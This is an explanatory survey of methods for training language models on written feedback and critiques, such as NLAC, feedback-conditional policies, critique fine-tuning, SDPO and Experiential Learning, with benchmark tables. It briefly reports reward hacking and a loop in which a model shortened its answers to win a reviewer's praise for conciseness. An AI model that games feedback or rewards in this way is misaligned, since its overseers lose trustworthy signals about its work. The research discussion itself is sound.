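In the methods described so far, the critique covers a finished answer. An agent that deals with customers or uses software takes many actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. If it cancels an order without checking the customer's identity, the mistake may become apparent only at the end, so a useful critique has to predict where an action will lead.

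Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, trained a critic to make such predictions in words. In a conventional *actor-critic* method, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the total future reward Q after taking action a in situation s. The critic learns from one step at a time, using the *Bellman equation*. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, this is

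Q(s, a) = r + average of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. Natural Language Actor-Critic, or NLAC, replaces these numbers with descriptions:

1. The critic reads the situation and the action, and predicts in a short text what will happen and whether the agent will succeed.
2. For training, the model sees what actually happened next and predicts the future from there. It combines both into a new description, with more emphasis on the immediate next step.
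3. The critic learns to produce this better-informed description before it knows the next step.
4. The model turns the prediction into a critique, such as "Cancelling now will break the rules because the customer hasn't proved who they are."
5. The policy revises its action after reading the critique, then learns to choose the revised action without it.

One language model performs all these roles with different prompts. NLAC trains the critic with rewards from the environment but needs no reference answers. Unlike RLTF-SD, it trains the model to imitate revised actions without first testing whether they earn a higher reward, so it depends heavily on the quality of the critiques.

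The experiments covered difficult maths problems, the guessing game 20 Questions and simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. All figures are success rates in per cent:

| Model and method | Maths | 20 Questions | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 52.3 | 17.2 | 31 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 32 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NLAC | 56.2 | 26.0 | 42 | 22 |
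| QwQ-32B, PPO | 73.4 | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| QwQ-32B, GRPO | 71.8 | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B, NLAC | 72.7 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

NLAC's advantage on customer service was much smaller for the larger model. For the shop, its lead over the better of the two scalar methods fell from 10 percentage points to 4. On maths, the larger model did slightly better with PPO than with NLAC. Hong and colleagues explain that a maths solution counts as a single action in their set-up, so there are no later steps for the critic to predict.

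NLAC can also learn from old attempts, because its updates don't require new ones from the current policy. When half of each training batch came from old attempts, the larger model succeeded on 58% of the shop tasks and 41% of the airline tasks, about the same as with new attempts alone.

A scalar critic was still better at forecasting success. To compare the critics, Hong and colleagues had another language model convert each written critique into a probability of success. For the larger model, the scalar critic explained 41% of the variation in shop outcomes, compared with 33% for the trained language critic and 18% for an untrained one. The critiques were more useful for revising an action than for choosing among several. The smaller model succeeded in 29% of shop cases when it sampled several actions and imitated the one with the most favourable critique, and in 42% when it used the critique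 to revise its action.

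## Can a model learn directly from the words of the feedback?

Training on revised answers requires a second attempt at each prompt and usually a check that it is better than the first. Other methods skip the revision and train on the feedback itself. The model learns either to predict an answer from the feedback it received, or to predict the feedback from the answer. For the faulty Python function, the training examples look like this:

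| Method | The model reads | The model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-conditional policy | "Don't include n", then the task | The faulty function |
| Critique fine-tuning and RLTF-FM | The task and the faulty function | "Don't include n" |

The model learns to write the faulty function after the critical comment, and good functions after comments such as "Correct and clear". In use, the developer puts such praise before the task. The comment describes the answer that follows and isn't an instruction, so after training on the example above, "Don't include n" would, if anything, make the model more likely to include n.

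### Chain of Hindsight

An early version of this idea used little more than the words "good" and "bad". In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) trained models on sequences containing a question, a poor answer labelled "Bad" and a better one labelled "Good". The loss covered only the answers, and after training, the prompt asked for a "Good" one. Some sequences had fuller wording, such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary", but the researchers produced all of it by filling in templates from human ratings.

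Human evaluators preferred Chain of Hindsight's summaries in 45.3% of comparisons with those of a model trained by reinforcement learning on a scalar reward model. They preferred the scalar method's summaries in 30.8% and called the rest ties. The fuller wording contributed little to this result, since a version with only the two labels still beat the scalar method by 42.4% to 32.1%. When evaluators compared the two versions directly, they preferred the fuller wording 15.1% of the time and the plain labels 10.6%, with 74.3% ties. The small difference isn't surprising, because a template filled in from a rating contains hardly more information than the rating.

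### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues extended the approach to free text in September 2025. Their *feedback-conditional policy* starts from a reference policy π_ref, the model before this training, and a source of feedback that makes comment c on answer y with probability p(c | x, y). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an answer was y, given that it received the comment c:

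P(y | x, c) = π_ref(y | x) × p(c | x, y) / sum over all answers y′ of π_ref(y′ | x) × p(c | x, y′)

This is the *posterior*, and the policy is trained to match it. Suppose the reference policy writes a good answer with probability 0.2 and a bad one with probability 0.8. A reviewer praises the good answer 90% of the time and the bad one 10% of the time. The products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the probability of the good answer, given praise, is 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69. Given criticism, it is about 0.03.

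The effect of praise depends heavily on how often the reference policy already writes the good answer. If it did so only 1% of the time, praise would raise this to about 8%, but the probability of an answer it never writes would stay at zero.

The posterior for praise is also the policy that maximises the average of log p(praise | x, y) minus the KL divergence from the reference policy. This log probability is therefore a scalar reward implied by praise, about −0.1 for the good answer and −2.3 for the bad one. The method's advantage is that nobody has to calculate this reward. Developers couldn't calculate it for human reviewers, because they can collect a person's comments but can't observe how likely the person was to make a particular comment.

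Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by reversing the KL divergence, which depends on which of its two distributions supplies the samples. If the samples come from the policy, the calculation needs the probability of the praise. If they come from the posterior, examples of answers and comments are enough, and the goal becomes ordinary next-token training:

maximise the average of log π(y | x, c)

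The *offline* stage, which uses a fixed set of answers, then takes three steps:

1. The reference policy answers each prompt.
2. A person or a model comments on the answer.
3. The comment goes before the prompt, between two special markers, and the model learns to write the answer that received it.

In principle, nobody has to sort the comments into positive and negative. Luo and colleagues hope the model will combine what it learns from mixed comments. After training on answers described as "correct but redundant" and others described as "compact but wrong", it might write one that is correct and compact. They compare this to an image generator that can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after training only on images of bananas on tables and people on surfboards. The formula doesn't guarantee such combinations, because it applies only to comments that the reference policy's answers could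 receive.

### Repeated rounds of praise

In the *online* stage, which Luo and colleagues call bootstrapping, the model generates its own training data. It reads a randomly chosen piece of praise and a prompt, then writes an answer. The reviewer comments on this answer, and the model trains on the answer with the reviewer's comment in place of the praise. If the model was given "correct and clear" as its praise but the reviewer finds the answer wrong and muddled, the model trains on the answer as an example of wrong and muddled work.

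Each round starts from a better policy. In the example, the good answer's probability after praise would rise from 0.69 to 0.95 in the next round and to 0.99 in the one after, assuming that the model learns each posterior perfectly and that the praise always has the same wording. After t rounds, the probability of an answer is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × p(praise | x, y)ᵗ

so the reviewer's preferences count for more each time, while the reference policy still counts only once. Many rounds would therefore favour whatever the reviewer is most likely to praise, much as ordinary reinforcement learning does when the KL penalty is weak.

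Luo and colleagues saw a harmful form of this when the praise mentioned conciseness. The model wrote shorter answers, the reviewer called them concise, and training on those comments made the next answers even shorter. The loss also became unstable. When the researchers removed comments about length from the praise, answers grew steadily longer, as they did under GRPO.

### How it compares with GRPO

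The experiments trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to review its answers. For each answer, GPT-5-nano produced a casual comment in the style of a user, a professional assessment, and a score from 0 to 10. The feedback-conditional policy normally trained on the professional assessments, and the GRPO baseline trained on the scores. Another baseline, rejection sampling, imitated only correct answers.

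| Method | Five maths tests (%) | Three general reasoning tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, bootstrapped | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The offline stage alone did slightly worse than rejection sampling, and most of the improvement in maths came from bootstrapping. The final lead over the best scalar method was 0.3 percentage points in both columns, too small to count as an advantage. Two of the maths tests have only 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either would raise the average by about 0.7 points. The settings mattered more than the choice of method. With one update per batch of new answers instead of four, the bootstrapped policy averaged 35.3%. Replacing the professional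 assessments with casual comments then lowered this to 32.8%, still well above the original model. The results show that a model can match GRPO on mathematics, where scalar rewards work especially well, without a score in its loss. It did so even though GPT-5-nano scored its answers lower than GRPO's later in training.

The model also learned what the comments meant. On MATH500, its answers changed with the comment before the prompt:

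| Comment before the prompt | Correct answers (%) | Answers containing code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5 | 22.7 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1 | 46.3 |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9 | 74.3 |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1 | 55.6 |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, given the same comments in its instructions, scored between 76% and 78% every time. Luo and colleagues conclude that bad answers in the training data don't limit how well the model performs when prompted with praise.

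However, the original model already solved 63.8% of these problems, so praise added less than 5 points while harsh criticism took away almost 47. By the formula, praise should help much more. If a reviewer never praises a wrong answer, the posterior contains only correct answers for any problem the original model sometimes solves. The trained model falls short because it has to choose each token before anyone knows whether the answer will be right, and writing a correct answer is much harder than writing a bad one on request.

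### Did it work without scores or filtering?

Luo and colleagues say that their method works "without relying on verifiers, scalar conversion, or data filtering". This is true of the loss, but the experiments used all three to prepare the data:

- The original model wrote eight answers to each prompt. The researchers discarded prompts on which all eight were correct or all eight were wrong, then chose one correct and one incorrect answer for GPT-5-nano to review.
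- They used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to decide which comments counted as praise.
- GPT-5-nano saw the reference answer, so its comments included a reliable check of the final result.

Choosing one correct and one incorrect answer also changes the posterior, because the selected answers replace the reference policy in the formula. In the earlier example, the good answer's starting probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and its probability after praise from 0.69 to 0.9. Part of the offline stage's improvement may therefore come from this selection. The experiments don't show how well the method would work on feedback from real users, who usually have no reference answer and whose comments nobody has sorted.

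### Learning to write the critique

A comment used as a condition can tell the model what kind of answer to write, but the model never has to produce the comment's content. *Critique fine-tuning* makes that content the target. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, collected 50,000 questions with answers of uneven quality, mostly in mathematics and science, and had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer. The model reads the question and the answer, and training maximises

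log π(c | x, y)

When in use, the model answers the question without writing a critique. Training on critiques can still help, because a good critique contains much of the knowledge needed for a good answer. In one example, a student's answer wrongly states that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. The critique explains that meiosis produces them and identifies the correct parts of the answer.

Wang and colleagues compared this with ordinary imitation of answers. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks:

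| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| The collected answers | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Collected answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the collected answers | 48.6 | 57.1 |

The comparison with GPT-4o's own answers is the most informative, because both sets of examples draw on the knowledge of the same stronger model. Training on critiques gave higher accuracy than training on those answers, by 11.8 points for the general model and 6.7 for the maths model. The critiques' greater length explains little of this, since the maths model still reached 55.2% with shorter critiques. The quality of the critic mattered more, with critiques from the smaller GPT-4o-mini giving an average of 52.0%.

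Wang and colleagues also report that the maths model scored 50.2% on five benchmarks, close to the 50.9% of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and took 8 hours of processor time to train instead of 1,152. The 8 hours do not include generating GPT-4o's critiques.

The critiques didn't have to be perfect. The researchers checked 50 by hand and found inaccuracies in about 20%. In one, GPT-4o approved the wrong roots for the equation 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5 = 0. The paper's correction is also wrong, as the roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86.

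### Why critique fine-tuning failed on brief comments

When Luo and colleagues tried critique fine-tuning on GPT-5-nano's comments, the average score on their five maths tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. These comments were very different from GPT-4o's critiques. They told GPT-5-nano to write a summary of one to three sentences in general terms, without mentioning where the answer went wrong. A typical comment was that the answer was correct, clear and logically sound.

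Such a comment could apply to thousands of answers, and a model that learns to write it learns almost no mathematics. Training may also have taught the model to reply to maths problems with short verdicts, although Luo and colleagues don't examine this. The feedback-conditional policy used the same comments successfully because it was trained to write the full solution, so it kept learning mathematics. A general comment was enough to label the solution as good or bad.

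Luo and colleagues present this as a strength of their method, and it is a strength when feedback is brief. But their test did not include the detailed critiques that critique fine-tuning was designed to learn from. Such critiques may be less useful to a feedback-conditional policy. "You dropped a minus sign in the third line" explains a mistake well, but its opposite is hardly a useful description of the answer a user wants.

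### Predicting critiques during reinforcement learning

Critique fine-tuning uses a fixed collection of answers and no rewards. Song and colleagues, whose RLTF-SD method learns from revised answers, also developed *RLTF-FM* (FM stands for feedback modelling), which adds the prediction of critiques to reinforcement learning. The set-up is the same as for RLTF-SD, with Qwen3-235B criticising the first of two answers, but training maximises

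total reward for both answers − λ × average of [−log π(c | x, y)]

where λ is 0.2. The first term is ordinary multi-turn GRPO. The second is the loss for predicting each critique from the prompt and the answer. The update treats the answer as fixed when it calculates this loss, so the model can't reduce the loss by choosing answers that are easy to criticise.

These critiques were specific, unlike GPT-5-nano's summaries. Qwen3-235B had to identify mistakes, suggest improvements and state whether the answer was correct. A failed answer therefore provides a detailed training target even when every answer in its group fails. In theory, learning to predict critiques also develops internal features that training on rewards alone leaves unchanged when rewards are rare.

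The table shows the quality of first answers, written without a critique. Multi-turn GRPO is the best comparison for RLTF-FM because the only difference is that it lacks the prediction loss. Puzzle and maths results are percentages, and writing scores are out of 10.

| Test | Multi-turn GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
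| Shortest Path | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, after harder training problems | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Predicting critiques raised accuracy on Knights and Knaves from 35.2% to 88.0%. The gains in maths were much smaller, as they were with RLTF-SD. RLTF-FM did better than RLTF-SD on the puzzles and MATH500 but worse on writing. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques are easier to predict in maths and reasoning because feedback there is "more subjective", presumably a slip for "more objective". A critic checking a calculation will usually find the same mistake each time, whereas comments on a story can vary widely.

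RLTF-FM also improved second attempts, solving 77.1% of MATH500 problems after a critique from Qwen3-235B, compared with 69.2% for multi-turn GRPO.

### Can the model then criticise itself?

A model that has learned to predict critiques can also write its own after training, when no critic is available. It answers, criticises the answer and tries again. Song and colleagues tested up to five rounds of this on Knights and Knaves and MATH500, and also tried rewarding the model for self-critiques that led to successful revisions. On MATH500, adding this reward to GRPO barely changed how much the model improved through self-criticism, but adding the prediction loss as well brought a clear gain. The prediction loss lets the model learn from a stronger critic's text, whereas the reward only indicates whether a self-critique worked. The gains levelled off after a few rounds.

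Wang and colleagues had less success when they asked models trained with critique fine-tuning to criticise their own answers. Their best model solved 80.2% of problems on the MATH benchmark when it answered directly, always choosing the most probable token. When it criticised its answers and tried again up to eight times, it solved at most 77.9%. Part of this gap comes from the random sampling that repeated attempts require, since direct answers with the same amount of randomness scored 78.8%. But the critiques were also unreliable. On a problem that asks how many different pairs of one bowl and one glass can be made from four bowls and four glasses, the model once approved a wrong answer of 1 and another time rejected the correct answer, 16.

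Differences in training may explain the contrast. Critique fine-tuning trained the model to criticise a fixed set of answers, about half of them wrong, but not to revise them. RLTF-FM trained the model to predict critiques of answers it generated during training and rewarded it for successful revisions, so it practised both skills that self-correction requires.

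## How can a model that has seen the feedback teach one that has not?

Critique fine-tuning and RLTF-FM train a model to write critiques, in the hope that its answers will also improve. Self-distillation trains the model's answers directly. A model with a critique in its prompt often predicts better next tokens than the same model without it, and training can teach the model to make those predictions when its prompt contains only the task.

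### Rescoring an answer

Hübotter and colleagues call their version *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO). In the example from the first section, the policy writes a function, and the same model, now acting as the *teacher*, rereads it with "Don't include n" in the prompt. The update then moves the policy's predictions towards the teacher's. The teacher's prompt also contains an instruction to solve the task correctly and, if another answer in the group passed the tests, that answer. The teacher only gives probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position and doesn't write an answer itself.

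The loss adds up the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions at every position t:

L = sum over t of KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

Here x is the task, f is the feedback and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. The update treats the teacher's predictions as fixed, because otherwise training could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

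The same update results from giving every possible next token v its own advantage, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

Aₜ(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(v | x, y₍<t₎) ]

Suppose the answer has reached `range(1, n` and the next token is either a closing bracket, a plus sign or something else:

| Next token | Policy's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
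| `)` | 0.2 | 0.6 | +1.10 |
| `+` | 0.7 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.35 | +1.25 |

With all other tokens grouped into one, the loss at this position is 0.7 × 2.64 − 0.2 × 1.10 − 0.1 × 1.25 ≈ 1.50. The update makes the plus sign less likely and the bracket more likely. At `def` and `return`, the feedback hardly changes the probabilities, so the advantages are close to zero.

GRPO would give `def` and `return` the same negative advantage as the plus sign. It would give no advantage to the closing bracket, because the policy didn't write it. SDPO's advantages cover tokens that the policy could have written, so they convey the correction as well as the mistake, whereas Text2Grad's penalties on `+ 1` can't convey the correction.

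The policy learns a correction slowly if it gives the correct token a low probability, because the loss weights each token by the policy's own probability. If the policy had given the bracket a probability of only 0.001, the bracket's advantage would be +6.40, but the update would barely raise that probability. To save memory, SDPO calculates separate advantages only for the policy's most probable tokens (20 per position in the coding experiments) and groups the rest together.

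### SDPO's first results

The main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of contest problems. When a program failed, the policy's teacher could receive an error message or the input, output and expected output of a failed test. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

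The researchers held back unit tests rather than problems. Training used a random half of the tests, and validation used the full set. The comparison with GRPO is fair because both methods trained on the same problems. The paper also compares its result with Claude Sonnet 4's score of 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but that comparison is unfair because Claude Sonnet 4 did not have the same training.

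SDPO can also work without any language feedback. On science questions and tool use, the teacher read a successful answer from the same group in place of a critique. Hübotter and colleagues report an average of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO, though the ten results in their table average 70.0% and 66.8%. All figures are percentages, taken from the best point in five hours of training:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
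|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Chemistry accounts for about nine-tenths of SDPO's lead. Without it, SDPO averages 67.4% and the other method 67.1%. For these results, the researchers used one group of settings per method across all tasks. When they tuned each task separately, SDPO's lead in physics grew to about 6 points for Qwen and 8 for Olmo, while its chemistry lead with Olmo fell from 23 points to 12.

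SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's. In one chemistry example, the model trained with GRPO wrote "Wait" 25 times and chose the wrong option, while the one trained with SDPO gave a correct answer that was a seventh as long. Robert and Qader's review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that other teams' tests have had more mixed results, particularly on long mathematical reasoning.

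Since SDPO doesn't need a successful answer, it can also train on a single problem that the model has never solved. Hübotter and colleagues tried this on nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved within 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs. Repeated sampling from the unchanged model found one in 41.5%, and a long conversation containing feedback on earlier attempts found one in 35.6%. At the start, the teacher's own answers solved none of the nine problems, so the policy had no correct revision to imitate, but the teacher's predictions still helped the policy improve step by step.

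### Which parts of SDPO matter?

In the coding experiments, the teacher could read both test messages and successful answers from the same group. Hübotter and colleagues separated the two in runs of up to 60 training steps:

| What the teacher read besides the task | Policy's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Test messages | 39.9 |
| A successful answer, if available | 42.6 |
| Both | 48.3 |
| Both, and the policy's original answer | 44.5 |

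The messages added almost six points when the teacher could also read a successful answer, but they weren't enough by themselves. Including the original answer in the teacher's prompt made things worse because it biased the teacher towards repeating that answer. When the teacher wrote its own program, it reproduced the original program's output 30% of the time with that answer in the prompt and 10% of the time without it.

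More precise advantages also helped. Accuracy fell when the researchers gave an advantage only to the most probable token at each position, and fell further when they averaged all the advantages into one number per answer. But even this version beat GRPO. Part of SDPO's gain therefore comes from the content of the feedback, even when that content is compressed into a scalar.

The teacher also works better when it guides the policy's own answers than when it supplies answers to copy. The researchers fine-tuned the model on successful programs written by the teacher, much like the imitation of revised answers described earlier. The model reached 42.7%, six points below SDPO, and training needed twice as many generated answers per step.

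A teacher that changes as fast as the policy makes training unstable, because errors in its predictions feed back into its own weights. Accuracy with such a teacher was 36.1% before training diverged. It was 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start, and 49.3% or 50.6% with one that changed slowly, depending on the method.

### Does the teacher notice the mistake?

"Don't include n" identifies the mistake in the function, but a teacher given a correct solution has to find the mistake by comparing that solution with the policy's answer. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether teachers do this. They marked the errors in wrong answers to logic puzzles and maths problems, then measured how the teacher's probabilities changed just after the first error. They compared this, in standard deviations, with the changes after correct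 sentences in the same answer.

For Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, the results were:

| What the teacher read | Change in predictions at the error | Change in the probability of the wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 |
| A critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 |
| Its own critique | +0.16 | −0.07 |

A useful teacher would have a positive number in the middle column and a negative one in the right column. When given the reference solution, the teacher reacted slightly less at the error than elsewhere and made the wrong tokens slightly more likely. GPT-5.2 wrote its critiques from the same reference solution, so the teacher could in principle have worked out most of what they contained. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error takes reasoning, which a model can do while writing a critique but not while only scoring an existing answer.

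The critic also has to be good enough at finding errors. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence close to a real error in 57% to 67% of wrong answers, compared with 18% to 21% for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage because it was one of the two models that confirmed which sentences counted as errors. However, Olmo-3-32B's own critiques also made its predictions change more at errors, by 0.40 to 0.54 standard deviations.

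Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy that links this difference to training results. The critic copied the correct steps of the policy's answer word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Training with these critiques gave accuracy 5.3 percentage points higher than training with reference solutions, and 16.1 points higher than GRPO. A teacher given the reference solution changed its predictions at every token, including correct ones, while a teacher given the critique changed them mainly at the errors.

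### On-policy context distillation

The text in the teacher's prompt doesn't have to be about the answer it rescores. It can be any text that improves the model's work, such as instructions for medical questions or lessons from earlier problems. *Context distillation* trains a model to behave as if it had such a text in its prompt. Earlier versions did this by imitating answers written by the teacher, so the policy never learned how to continue from its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use the policy's own answers instead. "On-policy" means that the answers come from the model in training. For a context c, the loss is

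L = average over x and y of (1/|y|) × sum over t of KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) )

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Apart from this averaging, it is SDPO's loss with any useful text in place of the feedback, and the teacher can be a different model.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B solved maths problems and wrote general lessons after each, without seeing the correct answers. One lesson was that modular arithmetic often reveals repeating patterns. Lessons from ten problems then went into the teacher's prompt:

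| Method | Accuracy on new maths problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 75.0 |
| Original model with the lessons in its prompt | 77.6 |
| Context distillation from the teacher's answers | 78.5 |
| On-policy context distillation | 79.7 |

The trained policy did better than the original model with the lessons in its prompt, probably because it was also trained on thousands more problems. The gain over ordinary context distillation is small, and may be overstated because the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy.

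On a separate set of validation problems, the model's accuracy was 75.1%. Adding the lessons to its prompt raised this to 77.4%, while adding the earlier solutions they came from lowered it to 70.5%. As with SDPO, a stable teacher was important. On the puzzle game Sokoban, training with a frozen teacher reached 53.9%, compared with 18.8% when the teacher changed along with the policy.

### Turning a judge into a coach

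*Experiential Learning*, which Ye and colleagues introduced in July 2026, applies on-policy context distillation to tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a travel guide. It uses a judge with a rubric but trains on the judge's advice instead of its score:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. A language model, the *coach*, reads each answer and the rubric for that prompt. It assesses the answer and gives it a score from 1 to 10, which training ignores.
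3. The coach then writes general advice for similar tasks.
4. The advice goes into the prompt of the teacher, normally a frozen copy of the original policy, which rescores the answer.
5. The policy moves towards the teacher's predictions.

The loss is the same as above, with the coach's advice e as the context, so the teacher's predictions are π_teacher(· | e, x, y₍<t₎). The advice differs for each answer y because it comes from the assessment of that answer.

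In one example, a user asks for a disclaimer stating that a mental wellness app doesn't replace professional care. After assessing the policy's draft, the coach advises stating first what a service does not provide, then following each limitation with advice on where to find that help. This would improve many disclaimers. Other advice is much less useful. For factual questions, one coach mostly recommended accuracy, clarity and directness, which a model has almost certainly learned already.

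In the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B described earlier, general advice led to a slightly higher score than the full assessment. The difference was larger on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions and wasn't used in training. The original model scored 68.0%, the one trained with advice 68.8%, and the one trained with full assessments 64.6%. Ye and colleagues think an assessment in the prompt makes the teacher more likely to write criticism than to solve the task, and that the policy then imitates this. When they added the policy's answer to the assessment, training broke down within a few steps.

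In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar but weaker pattern in mathematics. They replaced solutions of about 660 tokens with hints of 18 to 39 tokens, such as the name of a method. The best hints raised peak accuracy from 63.4% to 64.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 66.7% to 68.2% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did best with full solutions, perhaps because a hint helps only a model that can work out the remaining steps.

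### Coaching compared with rubric scores

Ye and colleagues compared Experiential Learning with GRPO under closely matched conditions. Both methods used the same 7,500 user prompts and the same rubrics written by GPT-4o, with eight answers per prompt. They also used the same feedback model, either the original policy or GPT-4o. GRPO trained on the feedback model's 1–10 rating, while Experiential Learning trained on its advice.

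| Policy | Feedback from | Method | WildChat | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | Arena-Hard 2 | Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | Original model | 78.1 | 34.5 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself | GRPO | 79.2 | 37.3 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself | Experiential Learning | 80.0 | 40.0 | 21.8 | 31.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | GRPO | 80.4 | 38.2 | 19.2 | 31.2 | 74.4 |
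| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | Experiential Learning | 80.7 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | None | Original model | 75.7 | 43.6 | 39.0 | 21.8 | 78.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Itself | GRPO | 76.0 | 45.9 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 78.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Itself | Experiential Learning | 77.1 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 26.2 | 78.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GPT-4o | GRPO | 76.8 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 77.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GPT-4o | Experiential Learning | 78.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 25.1 | 78.0 |

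The WildChat test uses new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, while the other four benchmarks differ from the training data. Experiential Learning did better than GRPO in 18 of 20 comparisons and tied in one. It lost only on AlpacaEval for Qwen3-8B with feedback from GPT-4o, where it scored 37.4 and GRPO scored 38.2. Its lead was largest on WildBench, at 2.8 to 5.9 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and was often below one point on WildChat and Creative Writing.

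GPT-4o graded all five tests, so an answer that appealed to GPT-4o wasn't necessarily better for users. Ye and colleagues say that a stronger judge confirmed the main trends, but they don't give its scores. They also averaged each method's three best checkpoints, which somewhat inflates both methods' results.

With either method, OLMo scored lower on all four unfamiliar benchmarks when its coach was GPT-4o, a stronger model, than when it used its own feedback. The benefit of Experiential Learning therefore doesn't depend on knowledge from a stronger model, although GPT-4o still supplied the rubrics. Ye and colleagues also argue that coaching reduces reward hacking, but this claim needs separate evidence.

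Replacing the teacher with the latest policy after each pass through the data raised Qwen3-8B's WildChat score from 80.0 to 80.7 but lowered its IFEval accuracy from 83.1% to 74.9%. Mixing in general prompts, on which the policy had to stay close to its original predictions, brought IFEval accuracy back up to 79.9% without lowering the WildChat score.

### Model ability, feedback and computation

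SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback in its prompt. It beat GRPO only slightly with the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. For Qwen3-0.6B, Hübotter and colleagues got better results from a mixture of 90% GRPO advantage and 10% SDPO advantage, but the same mixture slightly reduced accuracy for Qwen3-8B. Experiential Learning worked with a policy of only 1.7 billion parameters, though its coach was more than twice that size. Developers can also train the coach or critic for its task.

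Even a capable teacher only predicts what the model would write after reading the feedback, which is not the same as maximizing reward. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *I-SDPO* that the resulting bias does more harm as the model improves. Their method uses self-distillation only when every answer in a group fails, and GRPO otherwise.

Feedback has to be informative and correct, because the losses used in SDPO and Experiential Learning include no reward that could outweigh bad advice. For tasks without automatic checks, developers can improve either the feedback or the model that interprets it. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), a model rescored its own answers using feedback that GPT-5.6 Sol had written on earlier attempts. In *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026), a judge writes the feedback and a separate, stronger teacher can interpret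 it.

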